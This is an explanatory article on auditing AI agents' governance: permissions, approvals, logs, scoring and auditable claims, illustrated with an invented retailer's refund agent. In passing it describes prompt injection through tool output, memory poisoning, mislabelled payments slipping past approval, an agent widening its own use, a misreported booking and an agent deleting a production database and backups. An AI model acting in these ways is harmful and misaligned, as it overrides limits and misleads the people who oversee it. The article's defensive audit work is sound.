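# Auditing autonomous AI agents with a governance checklist: what counts as a satisfactory answer

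## What is being audited, and what a checklist audit is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. A chatbot only answers a question, whereas an agent given the same question may search a database, change a record, send a message and look at the result before choosing its next step. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office administration, and many of these agents can alter the live systems a business runs on. An agent's governance is the set of permissions, approvals, records and responsibilities an organisation uses to keep it within limits. In a checklist audit, an auditor asks the organisation a prepared list of questions about that governance and compares each answer with records of what the agent can do and has done.

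### The parts of an agent

Most of the questions concern parts of an agent outside the language model. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four components: the model, which generates text, including requests for actions; the harness around it; the tools, which are the services it can use; and the environment, which is where the agent runs and what files and systems it can reach. An auditor also needs to list credentials, memory and plugins. Credentials are the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. Memory is information that an agent stores in one session and uses in a later one. Plugins are add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions, including servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

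Writers use "harness" in different senses. In the April post it means the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, means the software that stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps track of the work from one model call to the next, and constrains which actions the model can take. Liu's sense is the useful one for an audit. The harness in this sense runs the agent, carries out the model's tool calls, and usually writes the log. The model may fail to follow a written instruction never to issue a refund without approval, whereas a rule in the harness blocks an unapproved refund whatever the model produces. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) prefers the second kind of control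 for this reason, especially for higher-risk actions.

### One refund, from ticket to database

This example uses an invented retailer whose support agent handles customers' tickets. Each month the agent makes 6,000 writes to the live customer database, such as new addresses and order statuses, and proposes 400 refunds, each of which a staff member approves or rejects. It also emails customers and keeps notes on them between sessions. It passes research to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for a narrower task. Of its six plugins, the retailer's engineers maintain four (ticket queue, customer database, payments and email) and outside developers maintain two (parcel tracking and translation).

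A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $48 back. The harness picks up the ticket and assembles the model's input from the retailer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the ticket and any stored notes on the customer. The model then produces a structured request to look up the order. This request doesn't reach the database until the harness checks it against its permission rules, attaches a credential that the database accepts and sends the query. The harness then adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. A request of this kind is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. Looking up the order and paying the refund are therefore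 both tool calls.

The order record shows a delivery two days ago. The model has the sub-agent check whether the courier recorded any damage. The sub-agent calls the parcel-tracking plugin, finds a note about a dented box and reports back. The model then requests a refund of $48 to the original card. The permission rules require a person's approval for refunds, so the harness holds the request in a queue until a member of staff has read a summary and approved the refund. Over the next few turns, the harness issues the payment, sets the order's status to "refunded", sends a confirmation email and saves a new note about the broken kettle to memory, each at the model's request. The harness records each request and result as it goes.

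Liu treats every step of this cycle as a place where a design choice can fail. An agent with no turn limit can loop indefinitely, and one with no permission check can destroy a user's data. If the harness does not keep the record of the run, nobody can later reconstruct what happened.

Surapani and colleagues also rank the participants by authority, from highest to lowest: the people whose request or data starts the work, the organisation that configures the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the systems that carry out the final operations. In the kettle case, these systems include the database, the payment service and the courier's tracking system. The tracking system is awkward to classify because it both receives requests and supplies text that goes directly into the agent's input. If someone had typed "customer is owed double" into the courier's note, the model might have treated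 it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Approval of a model does not extend to the system around it. Liu cites WildClawBench, a test that ran the same models inside different harnesses. On a set of long tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in Claude Code and 56.8% in Codex. Liu concedes that such figures are not clean estimates of what a harness contributes, but an eight-point gap with the same model is enough reason to audit the combination that the retailer runs.

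### Five features that a review of text does not reach

In a conventional review of a language model, reviewers check whether its text is accurate, polite and free of forbidden content. The retailer's confirmation email could pass all of these checks even if the agent had done something wrong.

Production write access is the ability to change live systems or data that a business or its customers depend on. If the model gets one digit of the order number wrong in its request to the database, it can mark a stranger's order as "refunded" even though the email to the customer looks correct. The audit has to establish which records the agent can change and what prevents it from changing others. IMDA includes read versus write access among the factors that determine how severe a failure can be, since an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it.

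An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can fully undo within the time that matters. A wrong delivery address, for example, is easy to correct in the morning, but once the van has left, the parcel is lost. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse because it triggers further obligations, as a sale or a contract does. A reviewer can't tell any of this from the wording of an email, so someone has to decide in advance which actions need a person's agreement.

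An agent with persistent memory can make a mistake long after the event that caused it. For example, a customer might write in March, "As your manager confirmed, I never need to return items," and the agent might save this as a fact about her account. If it proposes a refund without a return in June, a reviewer who reads the June ticket will find a reply consistent with everything on file. Liu notes more generally that standard model evaluations cannot detect a corruption of memory that occurred two sessions earlier. The auditor therefore asks who or what can write to memory, and who checks its contents. IMDA notes that privacy risk also increases when an agent can store personal data across sessions.

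Delegation passes on a task and some authority to carry it out, and the difficulty is permission. The research sub-agent needs to read parcel data. If the harness gives it all the main agent's access, the sub-agent can also write to the customer database. If the sub-agent calls an MCP server that holds broader credentials, it may be able to do things the main agent cannot. The customer's email would look the same in every case. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that an auditor needs to know which credential an agent used, and also whose authority it exercised, for which task and through which chain of delegation.

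Liu argues that a plugin, an MCP server or even a plain text file of instructions is in effect executable, because the model reads it and the harness lets the model act on it through tool calls. Two of the retailer's six plugins come from outside developers, and a new version of either could change the agent's behaviour even if the model and the retailer's own instructions stayed the same. Reviewing replies from before such a change would not show how the agent behaves now. The auditor therefore asks who wrote what the agent loads, which version is running and who examined it.

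### Questionnaire, audit, behavioural test and certification

Four kinds of assessment go by similar names and support quite different conclusions.

| Assessment | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The organisation's own answers, sometimes with supporting documents | An account of what the organisation says it does |
| Audit | Fixed criteria, and evidence that an auditor obtains and evaluates | A finding on how far the evidence meets the criteria |
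| Behavioural test | Tasks, a working environment and rules for grading | How often the agent did what the graders wanted on those tasks |
| Certification | An assessment against a published standard | A certifying body's statement that a defined system or organisation met the standard |

On a questionnaire, the retailer answers yes to the question "Does a person approve every refund?" An auditor takes last month's refunds from the payment system and looks for a matching approval for each one. A tester gives the agent a hundred made-up tickets, some from customers who insist that a manager has already agreed, and counts how many refunds reach the payment stage without approval. A certificate might record that the retailer's approval process met some standard in the spring, but its value depends on the standard and how well the process was assessed.

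An audit differs from a questionnaire in being independent. The glossary entry *audit* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against criteria. Under this definition, an organisation may audit itself or hire someone to do so. The method is much older than AI agents, and the general international guideline on it, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), is in its fourth edition.

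A questionnaire is cheap, it shows which topics an organisation has thought about, and a blank or evasive answer is informative. But good answers have become easy to produce. IMDA describes a product from the Singapore company Cyber Sierra in which AI agents fill in security and compliance questionnaires by searching an organisation's earlier questionnaires, policies and evidence files. At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, it cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. During development it sometimes gave inaccurate answers because it relied on expired documents, or on old questionnaires based on them. Cyber Sierra fixed this by organising the source files so that the agents used only current ones, and added a step that checks each answer against the retrieved evidence. The auditor still has to check whether the live system matches what the files say.

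Behavioural tests come closer to the live system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, distinguishes a test's transcript (everything the agent wrote and requested) from its outcome (the state of the environment afterwards). For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In the guide's sample refund test, a script checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, another check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount to 100 or less, and a language model grades the conversation's tone.

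The result is a success rate, which can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Even at 99%, the retailer's agent would get about 60 of its 6,000 monthly writes wrong if each live write were about as hard as a test task. The result also depends on what the graders counted as success. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic thought this gave the customer a better solution. A retailer might not want its agent to find loopholes in the refund policy.

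A checklist is only a questionnaire until someone obtains evidence for the answers, which makes it an audit. Behavioural tests can supply part of that evidence. They are a good way to check whether an approval rule holds under pressure, but testers usually work on a copy of the system, so the tests are a poor way to find out which permissions the production credential carries.

### Where the question lists come from

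The first widely known list for agents of this kind is in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real tasks. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues sought an agreed baseline of good practice, so that after an accident people could tell which party had fallen short. In their example, a shopping assistant is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company that deployed it, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, and each could blame the others.

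The paper proposed seven practices: assess whether the agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for some, give it cautious defaults, make its activity legible, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to a person, and keep the ability to shut it down. Each practice came with open questions for researchers and the industry, such as how to keep reviewers from approving actions without scrutiny. No company could have answered them. The paper called the practices insufficient on their own and noted that none covered protecting agents from hijacking. The practices also did not specifically cover memory or plugins.

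Developers then began publishing principles for their own products. Anthropic's August 2025 framework had five: human control, alignment with human values, secure interactions, transparency and privacy. Singapore's IMDA wrote a framework for organisations that deploy agents, which the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind and described it as an extension of Singapore's general AI framework of 2020.

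The framework has four parts. The first is to assess and limit the risks in advance by choosing suitable uses and restricting what the agent can access. The second is to make people meaningfully accountable, with clear responsibilities and human approval at significant points. The third is to use technical controls, test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards. The fourth is to make sure end users know what the agent can do and, if they work with it, how to oversee it.

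IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The revision lists controls and logging as core components of an agent, adds the risks of several agents working together, and includes system complexity and reliance on outside providers in the risk assessment. It also addresses the rubber-stamp problem of 2023 with two things an auditor can measure: how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to decide.

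Most of the framework is advice about what organisations "should consider", and each organisation must judge for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The retailer could work through all four parts conscientiously and still have no pass mark for any of its answers, so anyone who turns the framework into an audit has to set the pass marks.

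## Choosing, ordering and scoring the questions

An auditor starts by listing the organisation's agents and everything each one can do. The auditor then groups those actions by the harm they could cause, chooses questions for each group and writes down which answers would pass. All of this happens before the auditor collects evidence and decides whether each agent may run.

### From a list of actions to a decision

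The list has to cover what an agent can do, which is often more than anyone intended. At the retailer, the auditor might check the engineers' list of agents, plugins and credentials against records kept elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), tells auditors to compare an inventory of AI tools with sources such as interface documentation, permission settings and partnership agreements. If the customer database accepts a credential that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete, and so is any audit based on it. Such gaps are likely. In a survey of 383 IT and security professionals, commissioned by the vendor Oasis Security and cited by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, fewer than 25% of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

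The next step is to group the actions by consequence. Surapani and colleagues use three tiers. Low-risk reads go ahead with narrow credentials and logging, the server checks medium-risk operations, and payments, deletions, outside messages, permission changes and software deployments need fresh approval from the owner. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, prefer classifying actions to giving an agent one overall autonomy rating, because the same agent can take both trivial and consequential actions. The retailer's actions might fall into four groups.

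| Group | The retailer's actions | What the auditor needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking up an order, tracking a parcel | Which data the agent can see and where it can send them |
| Changes that staff can reverse | Correcting an order status, saving a note | How staff would notice a mistake and correct it |
| Actions that are hard to take back | Emailing a customer, paying a refund | Who approves the action and what stops an unapproved one |
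| Actions that could prevent recovery | Deleting backups, changing permissions | Whether the agent can do this at all |

An action can move from the second group to the third over time, for example when a customer asks to change a delivery address after the van has left.

The auditor needs few questions about reading, and Shi and DiFranzo accept that some low-stakes reads need no human checkpoint. Most of the effort can go to the last two groups. It makes sense to ask about the inventory first, since every other answer depends on it, and then about actions that could prevent recovery. A bad answer at this stage can stop the deployment before the auditor works through the rest.

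The auditor decides which answers will pass before looking at any records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires this before the auditor reaches any of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Suppose the payment system shows 380 refunds paid last month and the auditor can match 377 of them to an approval. If the standard was that nobody can pay a refund without approval, the three unmatched refunds are a failure. An auditor who had set no standard might accept the 99% match rate.

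A standard of zero errors would be unrealistic for some other questions. The deployment checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes acceptance criteria based on the steps an agent takes or its results over many runs, rather than on a single output. The retailer could therefore set a maximum error rate for order statuses but allow no unapproved refunds.

Evidence comes more from records than from interviews. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a body of the US audit profession, warns that asking management is not enough on its own. According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, a US standard on audit evidence, inspecting records can show whether someone authorised an action, whereas watching people work is evidence only about the time of the visit. The auditor can check all 380 refunds but probably not all 6,000 database writes. A sample of the writes with no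 errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 5% of the writes were wrong, or 300 a month, a random sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in 22.

### Three published question sets

The auditor doesn't have to write every question from scratch. ISACA published four questions in 2026 for organisations deciding whether to let an agent go live. Shi and DiFranzo list seven that follow one consequential action from the permission to take it through to a complaint about it. Surapani and colleagues end their review of authorization research with eight questions for use before deployment, and ask for evidence with each answer, such as a policy, a log excerpt or a test result.

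| Question set | What the auditor examines | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, four questions | An agent about to go live | The chain of delegation; the approved tools; what the agent does with its access; a basic record of its owner, purpose, limits and retirement | Approval of individual actions; undoing mistakes; complaints from people affected; memory |
| Shi and DiFranzo, seven questions | One consequential action | Who permitted it; what it changed; the evidence; where someone could stop it; an independent check; repair; how to challenge it | The inventory of agents and tools; plugin versions; combinations of actions; memory |
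| Surapani and colleagues, eight questions | A deployment before launch | Tracing actions to a person; limits on sub-agents; checks after reading untrusted content; stopping calls in progress; reliance on the model's honesty; clear approvals; challenges; combinations of tools | Who publishes each tool and which version runs; repair; the agent's owner and retirement; memory |

None of the sets has a question specifically about what an agent stores between sessions, so the retailer's auditor would have to add one. Otherwise the sets complement each other well. ISACA's questions are useful for the inventory, and Shi and DiFranzo's for the refunds and emails.

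Following a single action also exposes gaps that a list of features would hide. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a system with logging, human review and error handling can still fail, for example because the review covers deleted files but not sent messages. ISACA suggests a similar exercise, in which the auditor traces one finished piece of work back to the original human request. For the cracked kettle, the auditor would start with the $48 payment and work back through the approval and the sub-agent's report to the customer's ticket.

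Surapani and colleagues think most deployments cannot give good answers to two of their eight questions. One is whether permission for any operation depends on the model being truthful about its intent. Suppose the retailer's harness sends a payment for approval only if the model labels it a refund. If the model labels it a "goodwill credit", by mistake or because of injected text, the payment bypasses approval. It would be safer for the harness to hold every payment for approval, whatever its label.

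The other is whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits their combined use. The retailer's database plugin can read a customer's history, and its translation plugin can send text to an outside developer. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but together they could let the agent export the customer database one ticket at a time. Even if each plugin counts as a single tool, six plugins make 15 pairs. Surapani and colleagues found that existing types of mechanism offered at most partial protection against this problem, and that the three example architectures they assessed had no protection against it.

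There is little evidence yet that passing any of these question sets makes an agent safer. ISACA's set is professional advice, and the other two come from studies of documents. This lack of evidence is normal for the field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI systems and their connections, and more than 66% of those audits were concepts or proposals.

### Why "do you have human oversight?" invites a yes

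Almost any organisation can answer yes to "Do you have human oversight?" A manager reading a weekly report counts as oversight, and so does having a staff member who can switch the agent off if she notices a problem. The question does not specify which actions need oversight, so the retailer could answer yes because staff approve refunds, even if nobody looks at the emails. The person answering usually wants the agent to go live and has no reason to mention what goes unchecked.

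Published descriptions of human oversight are often vague. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers, technical documentation and governance frameworks. They counted a general statement about a "human in the loop" as only partial unless it was clear which actions people reviewed and when. By that standard, 6 documents clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action and 40 did so partially, while 40 clearly described how the agent used tools. One person did most of the coding, and organisations may have controls they did not publish, so the figures are not a reliable measure of how well organisations supervise their agents.

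A better question asks for four things: an action, a limit, an owner and a record. For refunds, the auditor could ask:

- What prevents the payment service from paying a refund that nobody has approved?
- Who can approve one, up to what amount, and who is responsible for changing that rule?
- Which record shows the approval for each refund paid last month?

"We have a robust review process" does not answer any of these questions. A good answer would be that the payment service rejects any refund without an approval number, that team leaders can approve refunds of up to $200, that the head of payments owns the rule, and that the service keeps its own list of approvals. The auditor can check each part, and can also use a test account to try to pay a refund without an approval number.

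According to the Center for Audit Quality, confirming that someone signed off on a review provides little or no evidence that the review works. Besides checking the sign-off record, the auditor should therefore also ask what the approver saw and what she does when something looks wrong.

Two of the published questions have other wording problems. "Yes" is the bad answer to Surapani and colleagues' question about the model's truthfulness but the good answer to most of the others, so someone filling in the form quickly could easily get it wrong. Their question about pairs of tools combines two questions, so a "no" could mean either that no risky pair exists or that one exists and nothing limits it. The retailer's auditor could instead ask which customer details the agent can send to the translation plugin, what blocks the rest, who maintains that rule, and which log shows what the plugin received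 last month.

Questions like these take longer to answer and to check. For looking up a parcel, a shorter question will do.

### Why 95% can be a failing score

Suppose the retailer's agent passes 19 of 20 equally weighted questions and so scores 95%. It fails the remaining question because one of its credentials can delete the backups of the customer database.

This failure also makes some of the passes less reliable. The 95% score includes a pass for recovery, which the retailer earned by showing that staff can restore the database from last night's backup. But after a mistake or an injected instruction, the agent could delete both the live data and the backup in the same session, leaving staff with nothing to restore.

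A similar failure occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, a rental management platform. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a token with broad permissions, a hosting service that accepted the deletion in one call without confirmation, and backups stored on the same volume as the live data. If asked only whether backups existed, PocketOS could truthfully have answered yes.

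Giving the backup question more points does not solve the problem. With a pass mark of 80%, failing one question is enough to fail the audit only if that question carries more than 20% of the points. At most four questions can carry that much, and four would leave less than 20% for the other sixteen. An auditor may well consider more than four questions this important, so some failures have to block deployment whatever the total score.

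Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, reaches the same conclusion with a different kind of average. His ProofAgent Index scores an agent from 0 to 100 in each of four categories: behaviour in tests, quality of instructions and other context, compliance, and governance. With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean of the four scores (the fourth root of their product). A low score reduces the geometric mean more than it would an ordinary average, but often only slightly more. If the retailer's 20 questions were split evenly among the categories, one failure would leave three scores of 100 and one of 80. The ordinary average would be 95 and the geometric mean 94.6.

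Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks", which include prohibited uses, serious safety failures and missing mandatory evidence. The final score is the lower of the geometric mean and a cap, and a hard block sets the cap just below the minimum for a favourable release decision. If that minimum were 70, the cap might be 69, however well the agent did elsewhere. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the index, and he tested whether low scores predicted failures in the company's own test scenarios. This gives the score some support but doesn't show that it predicts accidents in live systems.

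The US Department of War combines a score with blocking requirements in its cybersecurity scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The second of its three levels has 110 requirements, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Under the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a contractor starts with 110 points and generally loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A contractor with at least 80% of the points can get conditional status and fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. However, under the eCFR rules, it can postpone only one-point requirements, apart from a limited exception for encryption. A contractor that misses one five-point requirement therefore has 105 points, or 95%, but cannot get conditional status.

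Six requirements can never be deferred. One of them, escorting visitors, is worth only one point, so a requirement's weight is decided separately from whether failing it blocks a pass. Another is an up-to-date security plan describing each system, without which the contractor gets no score. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of the scheme and began a review, but first-phase self-assessments remain in force. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) takes a stricter approach to auditor independence, in which the weakest of three grades decides the result.

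Failing a question should block deployment if the failure could cause serious, irreversible harm or remove a safeguard that other answers rely on. The retailer's blocking questions would include whether the agent can delete backups, whether it can pay a refund without approval, and whether staff can stop it. Missing evidence on any of these should also block deployment. The list should stay fairly short, because an auditor who can stop a launch over an out-of-date job title will come under pressure to read all the evidence generously.

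There is still a good case for a graded score. Suppose five of the 20 questions are blocking questions. If the auditor reported only whether an agent passed those five, an agent that passed just 8 of the other 15 would get the same result as one that passed all 20. An unclear owner, an overdue review and a few unread alerts may each be tolerable, but together they make it more likely that a mistake will go unnoticed for weeks. A score also shows whether an agent has improved since its last audit, and helps an organisation with thirty agents decide which to fix first. The retailer's result should therefore read "blocked, 19 of 20", with the failed question beside it.

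Questions that do not apply can inflate a score if they are counted as met, as they are in CMMC. If 5 of 20 questions do not apply and the agent passes 11 and fails 4, it scores 80% by that method but 73% on the questions that do apply. The auditor should report these numbers and ask for a reason for each "not applicable" answer.

### When to repeat the audit

CMMC Level 2 assessments are valid for three years, with an annual statement that the contractor still complies. An agent can change too quickly for a fixed interval to be enough. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and a new or updated one after a significant change. For an agent, a significant change is a new model, tool, permission or use.

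A new model may make different requests from the same instructions, so the retailer would need to rerun its behavioural tests. The answers about credentials may still hold, because they do not depend on the model. A new harness needs a wider review, since it can change which requests get through and what the log contains.

A new tool needs its own review, and ISACA suggests that auditors check whether updates to existing tools also trigger one before they reach production. The auditor also has to recheck combinations of tools, because a seventh plugin would add six pairs to the retailer's 15.

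A new permission can turn a pass on a blocking question into a failure within minutes. For example, an engineer might widen the database credential to move some records and forget to narrow it again. The retailer should rerun the blocking questions after any such change, even if it postpones the full audit.

A new use is the hardest change to notice, because it may not change any setting. ISACA gives the example of an agent with permission to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, it starts looking up purchase histories, checking billing records and searching complaint logs. Its credentials allow this, but nobody approved it as part of the job. The organisation can detect this only by comparing what the agent does with what it was supposed to do, so monitoring has to be able to trigger an audit.

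Some of this could be automatic. Surapani and colleagues describe a possible design in which an agent's credentials work only with a particular configuration. The system computes a digital fingerprint of the model's name, the instructions, the list of tools and the contents of memory. If any of these changes, the credentials stop working until the agent is reauthorized. This would catch the plugin update that nobody mentioned to the auditor. It would also stop the retailer's agent many times a day, because the agent saves notes about customers as it works. The retailer would probably have to leave those notes out of the fingerprint and check them separately.

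## Turning an answer into a claim that records can settle

Suppose the retailer answers the auditor's question about refunds with "A person approves every refund." The auditor can't check this sentence as it stands, because it leaves open which refunds it covers, what counts as an approval and where the approvals are. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy the agent has to follow, including its version
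- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for getting from those records to a verdict

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The retailer could rewrite its answer as "Every refund the agent requested and the payment service paid in November 2026 complied with version 4 of the refund policy." That policy might require a member of staff to approve the order number, amount and card before payment. An auditor could check the new claim against the harness's log and the payment service's own lists of refunds and approvals. The claim is narrower, since it leaves out October and any refunds that staff paid by hand.

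Zhao adapted the definition from professional assurance work, in which an accountant accepts an engagement only if there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. The method leaves out some of what professionals do, including sampling and deciding how large an error has to be to matter, so its verdicts are not assurance opinions. For a claim that every action in scope complied with a policy, there are three verdicts:

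- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

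In the earlier example, the auditor could match 377 of 380 refunds to an approval. The other three contradict the claim if the list of approvals is complete. If the payment service lost one day's approvals and all three refunds date from that day, the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true. The agent fails this blocking question either way, but the retailer has a different problem to fix in each case.

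### What five kinds of answer can show

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Answers about an agent can be ranked similarly, from a bare statement to a test result.

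| Answer | Example at the retailer | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "A person approves every refund" | What the organisation says it does | Whether anyone has written the rule down or follows it |
| Policy document | Version 4 of the refund policy | What staff and the agent are supposed to do | Whether any system enforces it |
| Configuration | The harness's permission rules and the limits on its payment credential | What the agent could do under those settings | What it did |
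| Run record | November's payments and approvals | What happened, if the record is accurate and complete | What else the agent could have done |
| Test result | A hundred attempts to get a refund paid without approval | Whether the control held in those attempts | What happened in November, and what other attempts might achieve |

The ranking is only rough, because the best evidence depends on the question. A test in December can't show whether someone approved a particular refund in November. The configuration is better evidence than the run record of whether an agent can delete backups, because the agent may have had that permission for a year without using it.

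A configuration can't show what the agent did because it exists before the agent does anything. For this reason, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, separates the evidence available before, during and after a run. The retailer's configuration might include an approval step for refunds, but it doesn't record whether any refund went through that step. An engineer might have switched the step off for an afternoon, or a bug might have let some payments skip it. AS 2201 likewise has auditors test whether a control would work if people operated it as designed, and separately test whether people did so.

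The auditor also needs to know that the configuration on file is the one that ran. Zhao proposes checking this by comparing the versions of the model, tool descriptions and controls identified in the run record with the versions in force.

Test results need to be compared with those of a trivial method. *CatchBench* includes a test of methods for spotting unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. A scanner that combined five rules scored 0.654 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 on which both misses and false alarms lower the score, but simply flagging every permission scored 0.601. In one of the six sources of configurations, a rule that looked only at the order of the permissions got a perfect score, because the permission the task needed always came first. The retailer's refund test would have a similar flaw if the agent ought to refuse all hundred made-up tickets, because an agent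 that refuses everything would pass.

### The email that nobody had authorised

Zhao's main example is a firm whose agent summarises the documents in one matter folder and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a grant, a permission that an authorization server issues and records. The grant must cover the recipient and the exact attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

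The records are a log the agent writes itself, the authorization server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries. The gateway also computes a hash of each attachment (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), so the auditor can tell whether the agent sent the file that someone approved.

Zhao takes the auditor through five states of the evidence. At first the auditor has only the configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, even though its task involves a single outside lawyer. The excess permission is worth reporting, but the auditor can't settle the claim about March because the configuration contains no emails.

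Then the auditor gets the three logs and looks up an email sent on 4 March. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded its delivery at 10:02:15. All three records have the same recipient and attachment hash, so this email complied with P-7. The claim is not supported until the auditor has matched every other delivery in March.

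On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat interface but no grant. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant for this email either. The claim was about every email in March, so this one is enough to make it false.

The user may well have clicked "yes", but the chat interface belongs to the agent's own software, so a faulty or compromised agent could log a click that never happened or apply a real click to a different file. The authorization server is outside the agent's control. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this situation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under the July draft (IETF, 2026), a confirmation in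 the agent's interface is not authorization by itself, and the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server could send a notification to the user's phone, where she approves the request without giving the agent her credentials. An agent can also obtain grants on its own behalf, without a person involved, but P-7 does not accept those.

The draft is a work in progress, and a successor replaced it in September 2026. The firm's policy is the source of the rule that every external email with an attachment needs a grant, and the verdict concerns only that policy. The verdict does not show that the user objected to sending the document, and neither a confirmation nor a grant shows whether she read it.

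The agent's entry for the next email contains no grant and no correlation identifier, the reference number that links entries in different systems. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. As with the press email, the auditor can find no grant, but the lost log may have recorded one. The email is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

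In the last state, the agent's log is signed and passes every check for tampering. It lists three emails, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant covers the fourth email, but the auditor can't show that the agent sent it, so this case too is undecidable. It would help if the gateway recorded which program sent each message.

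Zhao et al. have not tested the method. They suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records and then deleting fields or whole logs. Researchers could count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable", and how often they reported a contradiction that wasn't there. Without such a test, it is unclear whether two auditors with the same records would reach the same verdict.

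### Three conditions for a supported claim

A claim of this kind needs three things before an auditor can call it supported: coverage by an independent record, approval of the action's details, and a complete log as well as an untampered one. Zhao proves this for a simplified model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one that the agent did not take.
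- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind for the period.

A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

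The proofs depend on a lemma about pairs of possible histories. Suppose in one version of March the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In another version it also sent a third email, without a grant, and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both cases, so any rule based on those entries must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

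Coverage means evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. If the auditor has only the agent's log, any history in which the claim is true leaves the same records as one in which the agent also sent a violating email and did not log it. The claim is false in the second history, so by the lemma no sound rule can return "supported" from the log alone.

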